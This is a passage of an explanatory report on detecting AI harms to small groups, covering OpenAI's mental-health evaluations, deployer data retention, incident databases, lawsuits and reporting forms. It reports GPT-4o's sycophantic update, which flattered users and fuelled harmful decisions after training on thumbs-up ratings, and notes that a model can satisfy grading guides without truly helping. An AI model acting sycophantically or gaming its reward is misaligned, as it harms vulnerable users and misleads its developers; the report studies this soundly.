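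Checking a sample of the flagged messages takes much less work. If reviewers read 1,000 of them, they will know what share of the flagged messages are real cases to within about two percentage points. They still won't know how many cases the classifier missed, because those are scattered among the nearly 10 million messages it didn't flag. If it misses more cases among people who write in a less common language or describe their symptoms in unusual ways, the estimate will be especially low for those people.

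OpenAI doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of its own system, but it warns that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably, and that its estimates may change as its methods improve. The estimates are best read as rough indications of scale.

### Whether ChatGPT's answers improved

OpenAI compared the update it released on 3 October 2025 with earlier models in three ways, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

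| Subject | Fall in the rate of bad answers in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | Good answers in automated tests, previous GPT-5 and new version | Fall in bad answers according to experts, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

All nine comparisons favour the new version, so ChatGPT's answers very probably improved, but it is harder to say by how much. OpenAI gives only the relative fall in bad answers in real use, so a 65% fall could be a drop from 30% of answers to 10.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The company also used the same written guides to train the model and to define a good answer, and a model can learn to satisfy a guide without helping people to the same degree.

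The experts found a smaller fall in bad answers, 39%, than OpenAI's other figures imply. OpenAI had previously reported that the August version of GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer bad answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further fall of 65% would bring the total to about 74% or more. The experts rated answers to deliberately difficult conversations, which may explain some of the difference.

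The experts agreed on whether an answer was bad only 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the subject. Two people who each call half of the answers bad would agree 50% of the time by chance. If they each called only 20% of the answers bad, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and 71% would be barely better. OpenAI doesn't report how often the experts called an answer bad, so it is hard to tell how far their agreement exceeded chance. Either way, an automated grader can't be much more reliable than the human judgements used to check it.

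OpenAI's results also don't show whether the improvement reached everyone in the groups it studied. Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. These people may be unable to tell a chatbot about their condition because nobody has diagnosed it yet. Answers to them could have stayed the same even if the average answer became much better.

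### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

Developers also learn from how users react to answers. ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Before a launch, OpenAI also runs *A/B tests*, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. These methods don't require a classifier or a definition of harm, but OpenAI's experience in April 2025 suggests that they can mislead developers.

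OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Among other changes, OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. Together, the changes made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes the ratings contributed because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

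OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to confirm this. It chose to go with the positive results over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It completed the rollout on 25 April, could see by 27 April that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version the next day.

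Average ratings can hide harm to a small group, just as average failure rates can, and they can even rise while that group fares much worse. Suppose 80% of ratings are positive before an update. Afterwards the figure rises to 82% for almost everyone, but falls to 20% for the one user in a thousand who is in a vulnerable state. The overall figure is

0.999 × 82% + 0.001 × 20% = 81.94%

which looks like a clear improvement.

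Vulnerable users might not give sycophantic answers lower ratings. Someone with paranoid beliefs may be grateful to a chatbot that confirms them, and someone planning to stop their medication may prefer an answer that supports the plan. These harmful answers would then raise the average rating. Splitting the ratings by group wouldn't help either, because the group harmed most could be the most satisfied. The expert testers had an advantage because they judged how the model ought to behave rather than whether they liked its answers.

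After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. Volunteers could include people from small groups if OpenAI sought them out, but it didn't mention doing so in its account.

The account also doesn't break down results by group, so it can't show whether the update was worse for vulnerable users than for others. OpenAI caught the problem within days of launch, but many users could notice the change. If the new version had been as pleasant as the old one for most people and dangerous only for those in a crisis, the company would have had much less reason to withdraw it.

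## What deployers know and what they pass on

Deployers often know who a user was and what happened after a conversation, which chat logs seldom show. They also have records of conversations that a developer's own studies may leave out. For example, Anthropic left out business customers' data when it let outside researchers study how people use Claude.

### What deployers can see

The clinic in the invented case knows that the man has aphasia because the diagnosis is in his record, while the developer would have to guess it from his pauses. An employer that screens applicants with AI knows which of them asked for extra time. An insurer knows which refusals people appealed and how the appeals ended. Suppose an insurer that uses a model to summarise claims reverses 10% of the refusals that customers in general appeal but 40% of those that wheelchair users appeal. The gap would be a good reason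 to check the summaries, even if the insurer knew nothing about the model. But the figures would miss anyone who gave up without appealing.

Deployers can also track how often staff correct the model's output. Nabla, the maker of the Whisper-based scribe that erased its recordings, said it detects errors from the changes doctors make to their notes and from comments they send through a feedback tool (Nabla, 2024). This works only for errors that doctors notice. The doctor in the invented case signed the false note unchanged, so it would have been counted as a success.

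A single clinic usually sees too few members of a small group to estimate a failure rate for them. If 0.06% of a clinic's 5,000 yearly consultations involve a patient with aphasia, that is three consultations. Nabla, a software firm, had processed 9 million visits in two years, which at the same share would include about 5,400 visits by patients with aphasia. That is enough to estimate a failure rate, but Nabla needs the clinics to tell it which patients have aphasia.

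### What OpenAI and Anthropic store

Software firms usually reach a model through an *API*, which lets their programs send requests to the developer's servers. The developer has to process each request, but what it stores afterwards depends on the contract. Under *zero data retention*, it stores neither the customer's inputs nor the model's outputs. The table summarises OpenAI's current terms and the terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which apply to Anthropic's most capable models.

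| Arrangement | What the developer stores |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's main text services, by default | Inputs and outputs, for about 30 days |
| OpenAI's audio transcription service | Nothing |
| OpenAI with zero data retention | Nothing, apart from images that may show child sexual abuse |
| Anthropic's newest models, by default | Inputs and outputs, for at least 30 days |

The rule for audio matters most for the clinic. If the scribe's maker uses OpenAI's transcription service, OpenAI keeps neither the audio nor the transcript, even if nobody has asked for zero data retention. If the maker then uses an OpenAI text model to condense the transcript into a note, OpenAI by default keeps that request, including the false sentence, for about 30 days. It would still have no recording of the silence that produced the false sentence.

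Both companies keep this data mainly to catch misuse. OpenAI uses its logs to enforce its usage policies, and Anthropic runs automated systems that look for harmful content. A false statement about blood pressure tablets breaks no policy, so it would be unlikely to trigger an alert, no matter how long the developer kept the data.

Many customers object to even this much storage. Anthropic introduced its 30-day minimum in June 2026 with its model Claude Fable 5, and customers, particularly those in regulated industries, found the model difficult to use under that requirement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that less than three months later, Anthropic introduced safeguards meant to match the privacy protection of zero data retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can keep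 the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems search it for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen passwords, and send any warnings to the customer. While Anthropic phases this in, some customers can use the new models with zero data retention. Eligible customers can still get it on older models.

OpenAI is testing a similar system. According to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI will see only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full details and can choose to share them. These designs make sense for banks and hospitals, but they let only the deployer read what went wrong.

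Deployers make their own privacy promises, which can rule out sharing information even where the developer would allow it. Baudelaire (2023) wrote in *All you need to know about Nabla's privacy and security features* that Nabla had opted out of data retention at every service it used to process patient data. The data company Snowflake, which helped Anthropic design its safeguards, promises all its customers confidentiality. Several companies may have made promises that protect the same clinic patient, and a developer who wanted to investigate an error would need an exception from each of them.

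### Resellers and downloaded models

Many deployers get a model from a cloud company instead of from its developer. Stein and colleagues give the example of Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral developed and Microsoft hosts. Microsoft receives the requests, so Mistral may know even less about their content than OpenAI knows about requests to its own servers. How much the developer learns depends on the contract. Anthropic's 30-day rule, for instance, also covers its newest models when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

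A reseller can also change how a model behaves. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that Microsoft's version of OpenAI's service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. If that filter blocked a patient's description of self-harm, the deployer might complain to OpenAI about something only Microsoft could fix. Resellers may also keep old models longer than the developer does. Amazon listed Claude 3 Haiku as available until 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API, so Amazon's customers could still encounter flaws that Anthropic no longer had much reason to fix.

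The developer of a downloadable model may receive no information from deployers. Burke and Schellmann reported that people had downloaded one version of Whisper over 4.2 million times in a month from the platform Hugging Face. That count doesn't measure how much anyone used it, because a programmer may download a model and never run it, and a company may need only one copy to serve millions of patients.

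*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, suggests that developers of open-weight models watch the modified versions people publish, study abuse of comparable hosted models and share warnings with each other. These methods might reveal that someone has removed a model's safeguards, but they are unlikely to reveal that an unmodified model invents sentences for patients with aphasia.

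A developer's repairs can also fail to reach users. A developer that hosts its model can replace it for everyone, but an update to a downloadable model helps only if deployers install it. Even if a clinic's complaint reached the developer and led to a better model, the clinic's scribe might keep using the old one.

### Deleted recordings

Only a recording can show whether a patient said what a transcript contains. Burke and Schellmann reported in October 2024 that Nabla erased its recordings. By then, the company's tool had transcribed an estimated 7 million medical visits.

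Nabla replied two days later that storing every recording by default "would raise more ethics and privacy problems than it would solve". It let doctors choose to store the audio of a particular visit if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed. This option may have been a recent change, because in the company's earlier account, last updated in April 2024, Baudelaire wrote that Nabla discarded each piece of audio after processing it and retained no recordings. Nabla still didn't store audio by default. Its help page *HIPAA* says so, and UI Health Care's *What is Nabla?* tells patients that the company doesn't retain the recording.

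Nabla also defended its accuracy. It had trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical audio, partly to suppress made-up text. A language model then splits each note into facts and checks them against the transcript and other information about the patient. This can catch what the note-writing model made up, but it is much less likely to catch the false sentence in the invented case, because the speech model had already put that sentence in the transcript.

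According to Nabla, nearly 10,000 doctors had given it feedback, and hallucination had never come up as a significant issue. That is some evidence that blatant inventions were rare. But doctors without a recording have to rely on memory, so they could easily miss a believable invention, and they can't report errors they miss.

On 30 October, Nabla (2024) reported that it had also run its own model on the 187 segments for which Whisper invented text in the study by Koenecke and colleagues, and that its model was immune to the problem. The result shows that Nabla's version avoids Whisper's known failures, but not how often it invents text in other recordings.

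Other scribes keep recordings temporarily. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) quotes the health company Kaiser Permanente as saying it stores recordings from a scribe called Abridge for at most 14 days. Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* gives the same period for UCLA Health and up to 90 days for Microsoft's Dragon Copilot. In the invented case, the second doctor changed the prescription three months after the first visit. By then, a recording kept for 14 days would have been deleted, and one kept for 90 days might have been too.

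Healthcare institutions may delete transcripts to limit their legal risk as well as to protect privacy. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog post about an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, says that most American healthcare institutions delete the transcripts once the note is final, mainly because patients could use them in malpractice suits. If so, a hospital may delete a transcript because it could prove an error.

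### Changes under an unchanged name

Suppose a clinic keeps its recordings and notices in March that its AI scribe's notes for patients with aphasia contain more false sentences than before. The developer may have changed the model, the scribe's maker may have changed its software, or the clinic may have bought worse microphones or started checking the notes more carefully. To report a useful finding, the clinic needs to know what changed and when.

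Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders can find this out. Using public documents and ordinary API access, they scored nine model developers on 29 questions about versions, release notes and similar matters, and seven hosting companies on four separate questions. One person assigned the scores, and a co-author checked the evidence. They call a change a *silent update* if it noticeably affects users and is not publicly disclosed.

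All nine developers offered some versioned or dated model names, but only five documented a name that keeps a deployer on a fixed version. Many deployers instead use a general name, which can switch to a newer model overnight. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two developers published a central list showing which version each general name currently stood for.

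Eight of the nine developers published release notes, but these covered new models and prices more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models. Only two specifically pointed out changes that affected safety. Choosing a fixed version helps only partly, because a developer can still change the filters or hidden instructions around the model. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering their requests was the one described in the published safety tests.

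It is especially hard to work out the date of a model change from errors alone when the affected group is small. Suppose false sentences appeared in 5% of notes for patients with aphasia before March and 15% afterwards. By the formula used earlier for comparing two failure rates, the clinic would need about 140 of these notes from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At ten notes a month, it would need 14 months of notes from before the change and would have to wait another 14 months after it. A model that changes as often as deepseek-chat would have changed about seven times during that wait.

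A deployer could find out faster by keeping a fixed set of recordings, with the speakers' permission, and running them through the product several times each month. If the results suddenly got worse, something in the system must have changed. The deployer still might not know whether the cause was the model or the scribe's own software, but it could ask both companies about the week when it happened.

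Contracts may discourage such tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers either restricted benchmarking or had broader rules against competing products, which might also cover benchmarking. A clinic that checks its own scribe is an unlikely target for these rules, but a cautious legal department could still object.

Developers and hosts could make changes easier to trace. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each model by a code computed from its contents, so a deployer that records the code can later check that it is getting exactly the same model.

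### What practitioners told NIST

Stein and colleagues proposed in October 2024 that governments collect and link information about how companies build models into products, how people use those products and what harm follows. For example, companies that host models could report how many requests come from each industry, and application makers could report what people use their products for. A government might then notice that many employers screen CVs with the same model, so a single flaw could lead them all to reject the same applicants.

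The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used this proposal as a starting point for its report NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report describes three online workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers.

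Rao and colleagues found no settled practice for sharing information between developers and deployers. One participant asked when companies should report things up or down the chain, and another asked where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to a traditional security flaw. The report cites Pratt and Tanjaya, who pointed out that logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent. Deployers also may not know which system produced an error, because some of their employees use AI through personal accounts.

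Participants also described competitive pressure. Some said that developers prefer to move fast even in high-stakes fields, and that there is little incentive to monitor a product if customers won't pay for it. Others mentioned the lack of incentives to report incidents. A scribe company that published its error rate for patients with aphasia could lose customers to a rival that had never measured its own.

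The main example of administrative burden concerns research. One participant complained that organisations can take months to approve field studies, even ones exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. By then the developer may have replaced the model. These delays are an obstacle to studying AI in use, but they are weak evidence of how hard it is for a clinic to report a problem.

Another participant asked how to tell whether certain groups suffer a disproportionate share of harmful events. Rao and colleagues list this among the gaps in current monitoring but offer no method. They also report a warning that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer are mainly unhappy users. Such answers could still help someone discover a harm, but they would give a poor estimate of how common it is.

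The NIST report records practitioners' views but doesn't measure how often information fails to reach developers or how many participants had experienced each problem. It also doesn't independently confirm the argument by Stein and colleagues, since Stein reviewed a draft. NIST has taken up the idea of better monitoring, but its report mainly lists obstacles and falls well short of the linked system that Stein and colleagues proposed.

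### Feedback that does reach developers

The pilot by Be My Eyes and OpenAI, which led to new safeguards for describing faces, shows that a deployer can pass on useful information. But Be My Eyes had two advantages that a clinic buying an AI scribe lacks: it was developing the product together with OpenAI, and most of the product's users belonged to the group concerned.

Feedback can also reach the software firm but not the model's developer. Doctors who use Nabla can attach a note and transcript to their comments, and Nabla removes names and other identifying details before using them to improve its models. A mention of aphasia would remain because a diagnosis isn't one of the 18 kinds of identifier Nabla removes. Nabla's descriptions of the process don't mention passing anything on to OpenAI, so its improvements may help its own customers but not other Whisper users.

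Large customers can get a developer's attention. Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them about its new safeguards, including a quarter of the hundred largest American companies, and gave them the control over their data that they wanted. Such customers could also ask for notice of model changes or for checks on how well a model serves disabled people. A small clinic would probably have to rely on its software supplier to ask for these things.

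A report to a developer can be useful without containing anything a patient said. Suppose a scribe company checks notes against their recordings and finds false sentences in 24 of 400 notes for patients with aphasia and in 8 of 400 notes for other patients. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The company could send the developer just these counts, the dates and the model version. Even if recordings could be stored for only 14 days, the company would have enough time to listen to them if it checked them as they came in.

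## What single cases reveal: incident databases, press reports and lawsuits

Companies that count their products' errors may prefer not to publish the count. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of the incidents there. The filings are meant to inform investors, so a company has little reason to mention a false medical note about one patient. Most such cases become public only if a victim, a relative or a journalist speaks up.

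### How cases enter the databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a nonprofit, collects cases that people submit, mostly as news articles. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. Editors check that there was a specific event, that an identifiable AI system helped cause it, that someone suffered harm or came close to it, and that at least one source supports the account.

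Once the second doctor had changed the man's prescription, the invented clinic case would pass the first four checks but fail the last, because nobody has published anything about it. Before that, it might not have counted as harm either, since editors normally leave out ordinary inconvenience and errors that nobody acts on. They also leave out general claims they can't tie to particular events, and they file studies of a pattern separately, as "issues". A minor harm that happens to thousands of people may therefore never be recorded as an incident.

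The OECD's monitor finds cases automatically. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the incidents and hazards and summarise each from three articles, favouring a country's leading outlets. The OECD plans to add public submissions and court rulings, but for now the monitor includes only cases reported in the news.

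*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a case gets into an incident database. Someone has to notice the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and tell others, and then the people running the database have to find the report and judge it relevant. If half of all cases survived each of the six steps, only one in 64 would get in. A chatbot's shocking reply to an English speaker can pass all six within days. The paper contrasts this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. People there may not have the money to sue, and journalists may not notice the harm.

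The AI Incident Database also depends on what a few people happen to read. According to the database, its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, contributed 3,336 reports, which is 57% of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted.

The OECD's method can also count a striking case several times. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so it may record later coverage as a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they got 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

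### Disability and combined identities

The AI Incident Database's *People with disabilities* page lists seven incidents. Four concern government algorithms, such as those that flag benefit claimants for fraud checks. The other three involve generative AI: text invented by Whisper, biased depictions of people by OpenAI's video generator Sora, and a claim by 26 Meta employees that an AI-assisted layoff process singled out people who had taken or requested medical or family leave. Meta denies that AI made those decisions.

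Seven is probably too low, because editors may have tagged other cases with a specific condition or not at all. A database entry may also give a developer little information. The Whisper record, for example, rests on a single report and lists the deployers as "Companies using Whisper", so OpenAI couldn't use it to find an affected clinic.

*Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) examines who appears as a victim in the AIID. A language model applied a structured set of criteria to 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents and identified 1,513 harmed subjects and their identity categories, such as age, class or gender, with 98% accuracy. Age and political identity came up about as often as race and gender. Harm was more pronounced for some combinations of identities than the separate categories would suggest, and was up to three times as high for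 adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites.

Age appears less prominent in an earlier study, *AI for All* (2024), which linked 60 of 189 diversity-related AIID incidents to gender and only 24 to age. The two studies may have counted different things. The study by Bogucka and colleagues would count a teenager harmed by a chatbot, even if the chatbot did not discriminate against the teenager because of age.

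The threefold figure describes documented harm, which isn't the same as risk. Political elites may be on the list because they are frequent targets of deepfakes or because journalists write about them, and it's impossible to tell which from the AIID. The study's main results don't report disability separately, and its method would be unreliable for a rare disability. If 2% of the labels were wrong, about 30 subjects would be mislabeled, enough to outnumber the correct labels in a category with only ten.

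### How the chatbot cases became known

The deaths and delusions linked to chatbots are the best-known example of outsiders revealing harm to a small group. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with personalities, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

On 13 March 2025 a mother in Utah complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). She said ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication. The public learned of her complaint only in October, when Wired reported on about 200 complaints to the FTC that mentioned ChatGPT. Several described delusions or paranoia.

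OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o in late April. Around that time Etienne Brisson, a Canadian whose relative had been hospitalised, started the Human Line Project, a support group that also collected people's accounts. In May Rolling Stone described people whose partners had come to believe that ChatGPT was revealing spiritual truths to them. In June Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported on users who had lost touch with reality during conversations lasting days or weeks. Hill ended one article by asking "How widespread is this phenomenon?", a question Raicu quotes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

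On 4 August OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it introduced reminders to take a break. On 26 August Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. The same day, OpenAI described its existing safeguards and announced plans for more, including parental controls, which it launched in September. It updated the model on 3 October and published estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis on 27 October.

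Clinicians' case reports mostly came later. In late 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs let them follow how the belief developed. They also noted that she had been short of sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which could have contributed. In 2026 Dolan reported on a series of cases at one medical centre.

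Families and reporters could document many of these cases because the conversations were still in the user's account. The man with aphasia has no such transcript, nor does anyone else whose only contact with a model is through a clinic's or an employer's software.

### Whether the outside cases caused the changes

Outsiders had raised the alarm months before OpenAI published its measurements, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI acted because of them. The company had its own chat logs, and it publicly explained what was wrong with the sycophantic update in early May, before Hill's June article. It may also have been working on the October changes for some time. Whisper improved between two rounds of an audit that hadn't yet been published, which is another reason not to infer too much from the order of events.

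The best evidence that the cases mattered is OpenAI's statement of 26 August. The company wrote that recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises weighed heavily on it, and that it was therefore sharing more. This suggests that the cases influenced when OpenAI spoke publicly, but it is weaker evidence that they influenced how OpenAI trained its models.

Public pressure can also affect what a company measures and publishes. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, warned that AI companies tend to share information that makes them look in control of the problem. Raicu points out that OpenAI mentioned its improvement in the subtitle of its October post.

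Other companies have also made changes after public cases. Allmendinger and colleagues mention that Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI, and that Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. But in *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that only 48 of 962 incidents in the AIID were tagged with a response from a developer, deployer or anyone else. Companies may have fixed flaws in some of the other 914 cases without telling anyone.

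### The lawsuits so far

By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in California, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In the Lebanese family's suit, a father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to kill himself. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a similar suit by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

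Some lawsuits concern people in groups that a developer could test for. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. In late October, the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

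Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Large passages of the complaints are identical, so the suits shouldn't count as eight independent discoveries of harm.

These are all allegations. A complaint presents only the plaintiff's side, and lawyers select the most damaging parts of a long conversation. But even before any verdict, OpenAI can compare the quoted passages with its logs, if it has kept them, and test whether its current models respond the same way.

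### What a court can make a company disclose

In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Mobley is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success, and alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. The case is also in the AIID. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) examined 36 of the database's incidents in education and employment and classed only three as stereotyping, including Mobley's.

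A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether a person or a program made the decision, or how other applicants fared. Some of this information came out in the lawsuit. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its tools during the period in question. In July 2025 the judge ordered it to produce a list of the customers that had turned on certain AI features from HiredScore, a company it had bought. Neither an audit nor a survey of applicants could have produced that list, and Workday had little reason to volunteer it.

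Further disclosure could include the scores that the software gave to applicants, which would allow a direct comparison between groups. This would be easier for age than for disability, because age can often be estimated from work history. Many disabled applicants never tell the employer they are disabled, so there may be no data to compare. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed Mobley to represent other applicants, but only on the age claim. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates.

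### What a single case can establish

A well-documented case can prove that a harm is possible and show how it happened. For example, if a transcript shows ChatGPT drawing up a plan to stop taking an epilepsy drug, the developer can study what the user asked, which warnings the model gave and where a safeguard should have been triggered. It can then turn the conversation into a test for future models.

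It is harder to prove that the conversation caused what happened next. About 14 per 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Mengesha and colleagues use an estimate that 18% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are in the United States, which would be about 160 million people. At the national rate, more than 20,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. So knowing only that someone used ChatGPT before they died is very weak evidence that it contributed to their death. What ChatGPT said to them, and how they responded, is much better evidence.

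Cases also can't show how common a harm is or whether it is becoming more common. In the AIID, Mengesha and colleagues found two individual American cases of chatbot-related self-harm or suicide for 2024 and six for 2025, including cases of suicidal thoughts. Recorded cases tripled, but the danger did not necessarily triple. They then estimated how many conversations Americans had had with chatbots to seek support for such problems, and how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

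| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

If these estimates are right, the number of bad responses rose even though chatbots became much safer per conversation. The estimates, in the millions, are probably too high, because the researchers applied OpenAI's results for challenging conversations to all conversations of this kind, and to other companies' chatbots. A bad response also may not lead to an injury. But even if the true figure for 2025 were a hundredth of the estimate, 40,000 conversations would have included a bad response, compared with only six cases in the database.

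A few cases also cannot show that one group is harmed more than another. The suits by the man with bipolar disorder and the parents of the woman with epilepsy are good reasons to test how ChatGPT answers people with those conditions. But no one can tell whether these people face a higher risk than other users without also knowing how many people with each condition use ChatGPT.

### The cost of relying on lawsuits

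Lawsuits move more slowly than developers replace their models. The ruling that let Mobley represent others came 27 months after his first complaint. The suit by the man with bipolar disorder, which concerns GPT-4o, became public almost a year after OpenAI replaced that model as ChatGPT's default. A fix prompted by the final judgment would come too late for most people who used GPT-4o.

A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff who knows that AI was involved and has lost enough to make the case worth a lawyer's time. Parents who have lost a child may meet both conditions, but a thousand patients with aphasia who each have one wrong sentence in their records probably don't, even if those sentences do more damage in total. The harms that reach court, like those that reach the news, are therefore likely to be severe.

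Many lawsuits end before a court decides what happened. Mengesha and colleagues cite a CNN report from January 2026 that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over suicides and other harm to teenagers' mental health. When a company settles without admitting fault, the AIID's editors still describe the wrongdoing as alleged. The parties often keep the terms confidential, and the evidence may never become public. The settling company has seen that evidence and can fix its model, but other developers, whose models may have the same flaw, learn very little from the case.

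## Turning many individual reports into evidence about a group

One complaint about a false medical note can't show whether the product often fails similar patients, but two hundred might, if somebody collects them in one place and knows which patients they concern. For decades, drug regulators have collected reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients and looked for patterns in them. A similar system for AI would first need a form that people can find and fill in.

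### Filing a report

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which systems existed or which one suited their problem, so a patient is unlikely to do better. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. The forms range from 7 fields, in the one OpenAI runs through a company called Bugcrowd, to 53, in the one from the research organisation MITRE. Of the four developer forms, only OpenAI's "Report Content" form covers safety incidents. The Bugcrowd form and those from Anthropic and Google are only for security vulnerabilities.

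Longpre and colleagues built their own system, FLARE-AI, to fix some of these problems. It accepts any kind of flaw or incident, requires only six answers, and asks further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. Reporters can leave out their contact details. They can also answer "unknown" when asked for the model, as most patients would have to. FLARE-AI then offers to send the report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

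Reports can serve as evidence about a group only if someone can count how many come from it. The comparison covers 29 kinds of information that a form might request, including whom the problem affected, but not age, disability or first language. FLARE-AI offers some general categories and a box for free text. A reporter could write "people with aphasia" in the box, but many won't think to, and some won't know that the condition had anything to do with the error.

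The forms may also be hard for some disabled people to use. Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found, but Longpre and colleagues don't mention any tests with disabled people, and their list of consulted organisations includes no disability group. The consultation improved the forms partly by adding definitions that appear when the user hovers over a term, but these definitions can be awkward with a screen reader. A free-text box is an obstacle for someone whose stroke has affected their writing.

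An optional question about disability would make it possible to count the reports from people with a particular disability, but those who answered would give up some privacy. The count would be too low if some of them skipped the question. For example, if half of the reporters with aphasia left it blank, their share of the reports would appear to be half its actual size.

### From a share of reports to a risk

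Suppose people with a certain condition make up 2% of a product's users but send 3.5% of the complaints. Dai and colleagues worked out when a gap like this is evidence that the product harms the group more often. They divide the group's share of the reports by its *base share*, which is its share of everyone exposed to the system. Here that gives 3.5 / 2, or 1.75. They flag the group if the ratio is convincingly above a chosen factor, called β (beta).

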